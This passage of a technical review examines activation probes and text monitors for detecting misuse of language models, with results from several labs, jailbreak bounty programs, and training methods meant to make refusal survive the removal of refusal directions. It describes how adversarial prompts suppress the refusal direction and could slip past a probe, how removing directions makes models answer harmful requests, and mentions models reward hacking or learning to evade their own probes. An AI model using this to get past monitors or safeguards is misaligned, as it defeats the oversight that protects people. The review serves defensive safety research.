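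The researchers also trained a probe on the same data that scores each token separately, to see what the memory contributes. It found 83% of the harmful passages in a test set, compared with 93% for the recurrent probe, which raised slightly more false alarms. The gap was much smaller when the probes only had to decide whether a session contained any harm (92.7% against 94.1%), so memory seems to help mostly in locating the harm.

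### What a probe costs to run

Linear probes on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per activation need about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model.

Operation counts leave out the work of moving activations and the wait for scores. Alfano and colleagues measured the full effect by serving Beam on four GPUs and holding back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on a fifth GPU, the system produced 0.6% fewer tokens per second, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because of the added GPU. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs instead, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first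 token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. For a provider short of hardware, 4.8% is probably the more relevant number, unless one extra GPU can score tokens for several servers.

Probes also shift some of the work from running a monitor to training it. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million passages, and a language model labeled each one by answering a series of questions about it. The resulting probe works only with Beam and only for one policy on cyber misuse. A provider with several models and several kinds of misuse needs a probe for each combination, and must train new ones when it replaces a model.

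### Probes and text monitors on labeled data

Anthropic tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The best linear probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than the smaller of two text monitors and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which the threshold on ordinary conversations would not reveal.

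In the Google tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower error rate than the chosen probe. The paper's text describes one of the probes as better than all the language models, but its results table shows lower errors for Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes were clearly better than the smaller Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of the long attacks.

Reflection AI reports the largest advantage for a probe. Alfano and colleagues split 6,282 recorded sessions into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and compared their probe with Kimi K3, a large open model acting as a text monitor. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. On the test set, the results were:

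| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages found | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions found | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's 20-point lead is in locating harm within a session. At this threshold, the two monitors are almost equally good at recognizing that a session contains harm. The probe's extra false alarms explain some of its lead on passages, but not most of it. On a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%, the probe scored 0.88 and Kimi K3 scored 0.78. The probe's advantage on whole sessions grows with a stricter threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 80% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 found 65%.

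Training explains part of the difference between Anthropic's result and Reflection's. Anthropic trained its text monitors on the same kind of data as its probe, and the probe did not beat the larger monitor. In Reflection's comparison, Kimi K3 received only a written policy, whereas Iris Cyber Probe had learned from a million labels produced by the same process that labeled the test set. If that process has quirks, the probe would learn them and score higher on the test set as a result. The probe lost its advantage on a separate benchmark of single requests that did not resemble its training data. At the same threshold setting, it found 79% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 found 76% and flagged 2.9%.

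A probe's accuracy also depends on where its training data comes from. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on sessions they had generated themselves, it scored 0.94 on new sessions of that kind, by the same version of AUROC, but 0.70 on sessions from deployment and outside vendors. Training on a mixed set of about the same size raised the score on deployment and vendor sessions to 0.84 and barely changed the score on generated ones. A high score on a developer's own synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work with customers.

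### Combining probes with text monitors

Neither Anthropic nor Google recommends relying on a probe alone. Both put it at the front of a cascade, but they give it different powers. In Anthropic's production system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text monitor. The final score for those exchanges combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text monitor score

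The probe can't block anything by itself. If the alarm threshold were 0, for example, a text monitor score of −5 would outweigh a probe score of 4.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts a request if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and consults a language model only if the score is in between. With the best settings, the cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests. It had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The saving is clear, but the error bars are wide enough that the gain in accuracy may be noise.

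The saving comes from removing text monitors from the first stage. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, a small text monitor screened all traffic and a larger one examined only a tenth of the exchanges. The small monitor accounted for about 77% of the system's cost, and replacing it with a probe cut the total to about an eighth.

A cascade has a weakness that its average accuracy hides. The text monitor never sees a request that the probe scores as clearly harmless, so

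share of misuse caught ≤ share that the probe passes on or flags

If an adversarial prompt suppresses both refusal and the probe's score, the text monitor never receives the exchange, so its accuracy and the independence of its errors don't help. Providers can reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold very low. In the simple bell-curve model from earlier, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 14% of misuse when it flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 66% when it flags 5.5%. Providers could also send a random sample of low-scoring traffic to the text monitor to estimate how much misuse the probe misses.

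Kramár and colleagues also mention a cascade made entirely of probes. Oldfield and colleagues (2025) start with a simple probe and add increasingly complex mathematical terms, so the monitor can use more computation when needed. This approach takes less computation than calling a language model, but it lacks the main source of independent evidence because every stage reads the same model's activations.

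More recent systems use probes to monitor the model's own conduct as well as misuse by customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which has activation probes as its bottom layer. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and human responders. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its training or test instead of doing the task, and presents probes that detect it. Alfano and colleagues are also interested in using probe scores to train models, though a model trained against its own probe might learn to evade it.

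### Misuse that had already got past refusal

The detection rates above include requests that the model would have refused anyway. Alfano and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence about requests that got past refusal. They ran the probe on the 1,282 successful attacks out of 15,507 recorded against Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan.

The probe flagged 1,171 of the attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards before Beam began its answer, and another 24 during the answer. That would have lowered the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe therefore caught 93% of the cases in which the safeguards had failed, almost the same as the 94% of harmful sessions it caught in the main test. If the probe tended to fail when refusal did, it should have done much worse on these attacks. The result is encouraging, although the comparison is rough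 because the two sets contain different requests.

However, the attacker got no feedback from the probe, so it was not optimizing its prompts to evade the probe. A determined user also needs only one success, so the number of tasks with at least one success matters too. Gray Swan gave the attacker 88 harmful tasks, and the attacker succeeded at least once on 77 of them. With the probe, 16 tasks still had at least one success that the probe missed. That is about a fivefold reduction, compared with about fifteenfold for the attack success rate.

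Anthropic's 1.4% result is also relevant to whether refusal and the probe fail on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the monitor did not flag it. A probe that responded only when the model was about to refuse would have stopped none of the attacks that produced a harmful answer. One likely reason Anthropic's probe does better is that it keeps running while the model writes. A disguised request may get past refusal, but the model then has to produce the harmful content, and its activations probably reflect that content.

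Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different monitors ranked the same attacks. The two text monitors' rankings correlated more with each other than the probe's did with the larger text monitor's. Averaging the probe's score with the larger text monitor's gave a much lower attack success rate than either had alone, while combining the two text monitors helped only modestly. This is evidence that a probe adds something a second text monitor does not. But the researchers correlated scores across all attacks, and two monitors can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. They also don't report how the probe's errors correlate with the model's refusals.

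The toughest test of Anthropic's system used people who were trying to defeat it. In a bounty program with payments of up to $35,000, participants looked for a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They ran the program on four successive systems:

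| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text monitors for requests and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One text monitor for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text monitors | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text monitor | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

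Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and none of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but that is hard to establish from a single vulnerability. If it were only as robust as the cascade of two text monitors, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the payment rules between programs, which further weakens the comparison. The data are consistent with the probe making the system eight times cheaper with no visible loss of robustness, which is still an impressive result.

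A bounty program can also miss attacks that work. No participant found a method that worked on every question against the cascade of two text monitors, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can disable a good monitor.

Kramár and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their chosen probe missed 42% of the harmful requests in an automated red-teaming test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google's results differ from Anthropic's partly because the two companies defined a successful attack differently. Google counted every harmful request that a single monitor missed, whether or not the same method would work on many others. Anthropic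 counted only methods that repeatedly got past refusal, a probe and a text monitor together and still produced detailed answers. Google's probe also reads only the request, so it can't use evidence from the answer.

### False alarms on real traffic

Anthropic ran its final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores live conversations without acting on them. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the text monitor, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would have blocked in normal use. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a final flag, so a probe that blocked everything above this threshold would be unusable.

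Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate of the system with the probe to the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first system of text monitors. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade of two text monitors refused 0.036%. These rates come from different periods and different models, so the small differences may mean little. The probe helped by making the system cheaper to run, not by reducing refusals.

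Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real misuse, so none of these figures is a false-positive rate. The figures also don't show how much misuse the system missed, because nobody knows how much there was.

Reflection AI's closest equivalent is a set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, some of them a million tokens long. At the threshold meant to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 18, or 0.56%. The rate was below 5% because the validation sessions are deliberately more difficult. Kimi K3 flagged only one session, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token. A company whose customers mostly write ordinary software might still prefer the text monitor for its lower error rate, if the company could afford to run it.

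Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues give no error rates from that deployment. On short coding requests from real traffic, their chosen probe raised false alarms 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the probe's rate, a million harmless requests would produce 7,000 false alarms, which helps explain why the researchers favor a cascade.

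### How narrow the signal is

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier at a single layer, the one where safe and unsafe text differ most, is enough to tell them apart. According to the paper, this holds in fields from law to cybersecurity and in 16 languages other than English, and the classifier is more robust than monitors that judge the text itself.

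This result shows that one direction can contain a great deal of useful information. It can't show that the difference between safe and unsafe text has only one dimension, because a linear classifier can succeed even when the signal is spread over many directions, as the simple models illustrated. The Google experiments also show how useful one direction can be. The two linear probes in the Google table use the same direction at the same layer and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging missed 99% of long attacks even though the direction contained the signal, while taking the highest moving average missed under 2%. But the direction couldn't separate that signal from harmless text that looked similar, and the probe using the highest moving average raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Using more than one direction seems to help mostly by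 reducing false alarms, which is what a product needs.

Anthropic's results suggest that the signal is spread across layers. The attack success rate was always higher when the probe read only some of the layers than when it read all of them. For the 46-layer model, the probe is technically one direction in a space of about 188,000 dimensions, but in practice it has a separate direction for each layer. Different layers may hold different evidence, or the same evidence with different noise, which averaging reduces. In either case, distorting the activations at one layer would do less damage to this probe than to one that reads only that layer. But an adversarial prompt can affect all layers at once, so reading every layer helps less against the attackers that hosted models face.

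If harm lay along a few fixed directions, the simple models predict that a probe would stop improving after some thousands of training examples. Anthropic's linear probe roughly fit this prediction, since it gained nothing from training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges. But Reflection's recurrent probe was still improving at a million labeled passages. The difference between attack and defense in cybersecurity probably depends partly on context that no fixed direction captures, such as whether the user has permission to test a system.

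A narrow probe is most dangerous if it reads the refusal direction. The companies measured how well their probes detect misuse but not how much they overlap with refusal, so the evidence on whether they read that direction is indirect. The best evidence comes from Reflection, where Alfano and colleagues label a refusal as harmless even when it follows a harmful request. A probe that only tracked refusal would score highest when the model refuses and low on harmful assistance, where the model has complied. Yet Iris Cyber Probe found 92% of the passages that contained harmful assistance and 95% of the harmful requests. Memory of the request can't explain all of this, because the probe that scores each token separately found 83% of the harmful assistance and 85% of the harmful requests. Other models wrote some of these passages, and the researchers ran the recorded text through Beam to obtain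 activations. The evidence is weaker than if Beam had written them all, because Beam itself might have refused at those points.

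## Training experiments that concentrate or spread refusal

Comparing finished models such as Llama and Gemma reveals little about the effects of concentration, because they differ in much more than the number of directions that control refusal. Several research teams have therefore used training to make refusal more or less concentrated, then checked how the models behaved. None of these studies measured a monitor before and after the training, so they provide only indirect evidence about monitoring. They also don't cover training that uses a probe's score as a target, which has its own problems.

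### More safety data and more false refusals

A simple way to change refusal is to change the share of safety examples in the training data. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, on data with shares from 0% to 100%. They suspected that safety examples cause false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) because the refusals in the data are so alike. In three safety datasets, the number of different two-token sequences was 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% of the total, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data.

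Their analysis tool, FlowLens, takes the activation at the last token of each prompt from every layer, pools these activations over many prompts, and finds the directions along which the pool varies most. Liu and colleagues keep three directions and use the third to track structural change:

alignment score = |cos(third direction in this model, third direction in the model trained without safety examples)|

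They measured false refusals on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Share of safety examples | Alignment score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 mixtures, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.94. But both follow the share of safety examples, so this doesn't show that the change in activations causes the refusals. The model that had seen no safety examples also refused 63% of harmless requests, even though such a model should rarely refuse anything. Perhaps the ordinary data contained refusals, or the scoring counted other failures as refusals.

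Liu and colleagues also state that more safety data increased the share of the variance on one component. This claim matters most here, but the alignment score doesn't support it, because the score measures how far a direction has turned, and a direction can turn without carrying any more of the variance.

Their proposed remedy adds to the confusion. It is an extra term in the training loss, which the abstract describes as a penalty on concentration. The formula is

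extra loss = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (the sum of all the σ²)

If the k leading directions hold 60% of the variance, the extra loss is −0.6, and if they hold 80%, it is −0.8. Since training lowers the loss, this term rewards concentration, which is also how the researchers describe it when they introduce the formula. With the term added, the model's XSTest score rose from 51% to 86%, and its score on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 74% to 84%. If the researchers used this formula in training, more concentrated activations coincided with fewer false refusals, the opposite of the paper's main message.

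FlowLens measures how activations vary over all prompts and layers, so a model's activations could be very concentrated by this measure while the difference between harmful and harmless requests is spread out, or the reverse. The study is decent evidence that training a small model on near-identical refusals makes it refuse too much, but weak evidence about the concentration of refusal itself.

### Training against disturbed activations

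In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's internal activations in ways chosen to do a lot of damage, and train the model to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that this concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. The researchers had expected refusal to spread over more directions, which was reasonable because the training can disturb any one of them.

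They compared the original chat model with two further-trained versions. For one, they disturbed the residual stream at the fourth layer. For the other, they disturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They then took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one in each pair, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the leading components. Finally, they removed each model's own refusal direction at every layer and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests:

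| Version | Largest component | Second component | Refusals after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

Two components account for about 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this concentration made the model more vulnerable to removing its own refusal direction. But the intervals for the two models overlap, and a gap at least as large as the one observed (88 refusals against 106) would appear roughly 15% of the time if the models were equally robust.

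The result for embedding-space training is much clearer, with 198 refusals. This version also had the least concentrated differences, so the order of the three models fits the worry about concentration. But there are only three models, and the largest component in the embedding-trained model is less than 6 points below the original's, which is a small change to explain a near doubling of the refusals that survive. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

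The second component grew to about 20% of the variation, but refusal still collapsed when the researchers removed a single direction, so the component was not a working backup. Either the removed direction captured much of that component, or the component could not sustain refusal alone.

A direction computed from the latent-trained model also lowered refusal in all three versions more than directions from the other models did. One explanation is that latent adversarial training gives a cleaner estimate of a direction that the three versions share. If so, this training should also help a developer building a probe from a few dozen labels. However, Abbas and colleagues plotted activations along their two main directions of variation and found that harmful and harmless requests overlapped more after latent adversarial training. A linear probe could use other directions, so the plots don't show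 that harm became harder to detect. Fitting a probe to each version would have shown whether it did.

### Training a model to refuse after its refusal direction is gone

Coalson and Hong tried to produce causal redundancy on purpose. Their method, fail-closed alignment, starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and repeats four steps:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
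2. Add it to the list of directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every listed direction removed, in all layers and at all tokens.
4. Train it on harmless requests without any removal, so that its predictions stay close to those of the original model.

They ran ten rounds, using 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of adversarial prompts. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

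Removing all the listed directions together is important. Suppose the first two directions lie along the first two entries of the activation (4, 3, 2). Removing both leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to learn to refuse using the third entry. Removing only the second, newer direction leaves (4, 0, 2), and the model can go back to relying on the first entry.

Coalson and Hong also trained a variant of Llama 3 8B in this second way. Removing all ten of its learned directions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 97%, compared with a rise from 0% to 1% in the model trained with joint removal. Yet each model had learned five directions that could trigger refusal, and adding any one of them cut compliance with harmless requests to below 80%. A direction can therefore be strong enough to cause refusal when added but useless as a backup when the others are removed.

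The 1% result is less impressive than it looks, because the training had rehearsed this very situation. A harder test is to compute a new refusal direction from the finished model and remove that. Coalson and Hong did this with two methods of finding directions, subtraction and optimization. The average shares of harmful requests that the models answered were:

| Model | No further training | Latent adversarial training | Embedding-space training | Fail-closed alignment |
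|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.0% |

Fail-closed alignment does very well here too, though refusal in Llama 3 8B isn't fully redundant. After the training, removing the direction found by optimization made the model answer 17% of harmful requests, down from 93% before. Each test removed only one new direction, so the results don't show how many more the model could lose and still refuse.

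In the table, latent adversarial training made all four models more resistant to removal, including Llama 2 7B, so the vulnerability that Abbas and colleagues reported is not a general property of the method. They used an untargeted version, while Coalson and Hong used a later one that aims the disturbances at producing particular harmful answers.

A model that refuses almost everything can also get low numbers in such a test, because it is likely to keep refusing after someone removes a direction, whatever its internal structure. The embedding-trained Llama 3 8B answered only 18% of the harmless requests in the XSTest sample, compared with 92% for the fail-closed version.

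Fail-closed alignment also made refusal harder to separate from general ability at the level of neurons. In three of the four original models that Coalson and Hong tested this way, switching off safety-related neurons disabled most refusals and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. After fail-closed alignment, disabling the same share of refusals reduced accuracy by about 19%.

### Whether redundancy stops adversarial prompts

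Coalson and Hong found that adversarial prompts correlate with a weaker refusal direction, and they also tested the effect of such prompts more directly. In a Gemma 2 9B model with a different defense, one type of adversarial prompt reduced the component along the refusal direction by 96%, and the model gave harmful answers to 82% of requests. Restoring the missing component lowered this rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. At least in this model, the prompts defeated refusal by suppressing that direction, so a probe that relied on the same direction would probably have missed them.

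After fail-closed alignment, adversarial prompts still weakened the directions, but unevenly. In Llama 3 8B, they reduced the extent along the first five directions by 10% to 58%, and no type of prompt strongly suppressed all five. The table shows average results for five models and six types of adversarial prompt:

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
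| No further training | 28.4% | 92% |
| Embedding-space training | 4.5% | 46% |
| DeepRefusal, which removes a single direction during training | 3.3% | 60% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 80% |

Fail-closed alignment's advantage over latent adversarial training is 0.44 percentage points, which falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). The two methods are roughly equal at stopping adversarial prompts. Fail-closed alignment refuses far fewer harmless requests, but this may be partly because its training data included 200 other requests from XSTest. It also takes about a fifth as much computation per training step.

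It is hard to attribute the improvement to redundancy alone, because latent adversarial training stopped almost as many adversarial prompts while leaving two of the models quite dependent on one direction. Comparing joint removal with the single-removal variant gives better evidence of redundancy's effect, since the two methods differ in only one respect. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate was about five times lower with joint removal.

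Making refusal redundant across directions did not always make it redundant across token positions. Llama 3 8B had the lowest average attack success rate of the five fail-closed models, at 0.5%, but the rate was at least 83.5% when an attacker could also control the opening of its answer. The two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5% in the same test. Refusal in Llama 3 8B seems to have remained concentrated in the first few tokens, the weakness that Qi and colleagues described.

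Persistent attackers also succeeded more often than the averages suggest. With 7,200 attempts at each request, they eventually succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2 7B, compared with 98% for the original model. Each attempt gives a runtime monitor a chance to notice the attacker.

### What a probe would see in a redundant model

The first five directions in the fail-closed Llama 3 8B readily distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The average cosine between activations and each direction is 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. For directions six to ten, the cosines are close to zero on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training push the model toward non-linear mechanisms that their search for directions can't capture.

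If they are right, a linear probe fitted to ordinary requests would rely mainly on the first five directions and miss part of the redundancy. A prompt that suppressed those five could keep the probe from flagging the request while the model still refused by other means. This is less dangerous than the probe and the refusal failing together, since the user gets no harmful help, but the provider would not be warned that someone is trying to get around the model's safeguards.

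In a further test on Llama 3 8B, however, activations extended significantly further along eight of the ten directions for harmful requests than for harmless ones. At least three of the last five directions therefore carry some signal. The near-zero cosines are averages over all layers, so they could hide a stronger signal in a few layers.

The five readable directions should make detection easier. Coalson and Hong removed any overlap between the directions before measuring them, so the gaps combine like the sides of a right triangle. With a gap of at least 0.04 along each, the combined gap is

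√5 × 0.04 ≈ 0.09

A probe that uses all five directions therefore has more than twice the gap of a probe that uses one, if activations scatter equally along each direction. Fail-closed alignment may have added signal, or it may have only divided a fixed amount among the directions, which would bring no such benefit. To tell which happened, we would need to know the size of the gap in the original model.

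A direct measurement would take little compute compared with the training. Researchers could fit the same kind of probe to the model before and after training, using the same labeled requests, and compare detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. The most useful test set would be harmful requests that each model answers. Researchers could also run the probe fitted before training on the trained model to see whether training had moved the signal.

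### Comparing three ways to teach refusal

The methods so far start from models that already refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead used three methods to teach base models to refuse. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers. Reasoning fine-tuning adds, before each answer, an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does.

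To find the parts of each model that matter most for refusal, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced the output of one part with its output on a harmless request, and measured the change in a refusal score, which compares the model's preference for refusal words with its preference for compliant ones:

effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

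If the score is 4 on the harmful request, −6 on the harmless one and −1 after the patch, the effect is (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5, so the part accounts for half the difference. A negative effect means that the part was holding refusal back. The results were:

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Parts with the strongest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 47.8% | 59.6% | One attention head (−0.33) |
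| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | One MLP step (+0.90) |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Several MLP steps, none dominant |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 44.2% | 36.0% | All tested parts similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | Two MLP steps (−0.44 and +0.25) |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | All tested parts similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 35.3% | 62.4% | Late MLP steps |
| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | One MLP step (−0.36) |
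| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | Late MLP steps (up to +0.48) |

Both the training method and the model affect which parts carry refusal. In Llama, the most important part was an attention head after plain fine-tuning and MLP steps after the other two methods. In Qwen, MLP steps dominated under all three methods. The strongest attention head in the ORPO version had an effect of only 0.19.

ORPO was the most robust method in every model, but some of its advantage could come from its training data. The plain and reasoning versions used the same 20,000 requests, while ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it a different set of 11,179. They nevertheless describe the training data as fixed.

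Two Gemma models showed similar effects across all parts, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues call redundant. Adversarial prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time against one model and 3.4% against the other, so spreading refusal over many parts evidently didn't determine how robust it was.

The pattern may reflect parts that depend on one another, rather than redundancy. Patching everything at once would give an effect of 1, but the separate effects of the ten tested parts add up to at least 2.4. This happens when patching any one of several dependent parts produces much of the full effect. Redundant parts would have small effects when patched one at a time and a large effect when patched together.

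The training method also changed the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning fine-tuning. Those two directions still differed, and their cosine similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.72 over Gemma's later layers. If a developer built a probe along the plain version's refusal direction and then switched to ORPO, a cosine of 0.72 would lower the probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.85 in the simple bell-curve model with a gap of 2σ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe would catch 19% of misuse instead of 37%. A provider that changes its safety training will probably need to retrain its probes.

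Another experiment suggests that refusal is best read at different layers from those where patching has the strongest effect. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the reasoning version of Gemma at the five layers where harmful and harmless activations differed most, and the attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the five layers with the strongest patching effects only lowered the rate from 38.0% to 32.8%. The first group was mostly earlier in the network, so a probe there could read a strong signal before the layers that seem to carry out the refusal.

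### The proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers want three properties at once: refusal that doesn't depend on a few parts of the model, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and mistakes that a small targeted edit can correct. None of their nine models had all three, and they propose that gaining one tends to mean losing another.

The researchers' evidence for a general trade-off is thin. They fault ORPO for refusing too many harmless requests, but plain fine-tuning led to more of these refusals in all three models. They define the second property as keeping general ability when someone pushes the model toward refusal. The ORPO version of Gemma meets that definition, since its score on a knowledge test stayed between 44% and 47%. Llama's scores fell to between 0% and 4% at a strength that barely affected Gemma. But activations differ in size between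 models, so the same nominal strength may have been a relatively bigger push in Llama.

The ORPO version of Gemma comes close to having all three properties, but whether it has the third depends on what counts as a small edit. Changing a single attention head didn't help. Pushing activations away from the refusal direction at five layers reduced false refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. This edit is still quite targeted because it changes only one direction at those layers.

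The findings are also somewhat noisy. Each of the nine models comes from a single training run. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice on 256 harmless requests, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance.

Redundancy probably makes refusal somewhat harder to correct, though. If refusal survives the loss of any one mechanism, changing one mechanism won't stop the model from refusing something it should answer. A separate monitor partly avoids this problem because a provider can change its threshold or replace it without editing the model, and that flexibility becomes more valuable as refusal becomes more redundant.

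### Rewarding a higher effective rank

A developer might instead reward the model for using more directions. Nakamura tested this idea on the small network whose versions can differ greatly in robustness despite having equal effective rank. The network receives 20 random numbers and outputs 0 or 1. Its main task depends on the fourth to seventh numbers, and its safety rule is to output 0 whenever the first three all exceed 1.

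Nakamura taught the rule by fine-tuning, with an added reward for spreading the resulting activation changes over many directions. The reward is based on the stable rank:

stable rank = (the sum of all the σ²) / σ₁²

If the strongest direction holds 90% of the variation, the stable rank is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If five directions hold 20% each, it is 5. A second term in the reward encourages the changes for different inputs to be perpendicular. The table shows how often the network obeyed the rule after Nakamura removed the leading directions, averaged over three training runs:

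| Weight on spreading | Effective rank (of 128) | None removed | 20 removed | 40 removed | 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 96% | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 42 | 94% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 51 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 52 | 78% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 50 | 52 | 71% | 34% | 10% | 14% |

A small reward for spreading seems to help a lot. At a weight of 0.5, the effective rank nearly doubles and the network still follows the rule after every removal. Larger weights barely raise the rank beyond about 51, and the network follows the rule less often even with nothing removed. At a weight of 50, the rule is about as fragile as it was without the reward. The extra directions apparently increase the reward without helping the network follow the rule.

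The apparent successes may be misleading. At a weight of 5, the network obeyed the rule 86% of the time when intact and 100% of the time after losing 80 of its 128 directions, but damage should not normally improve a network. Obeying the rule always means answering 0, so a network that answers 0 to everything would score 100%. The removals may have broken the network in this way, making it look safe, much like a language model that refuses every request. Accuracy on the main task after each removal would show whether this happened.

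Coalson and Hong avoided the problem with the reward by directly training models to refuse after the removal of known directions. This training could still produce shortcuts, such as refusing everything, so they also trained on harmless requests and measured how many the models answered. Effective rank is useful for describing a finished model, but a developer who wants a backup for refusal has to train and test for the backup itself.

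## What happens when monitors are put under pressure

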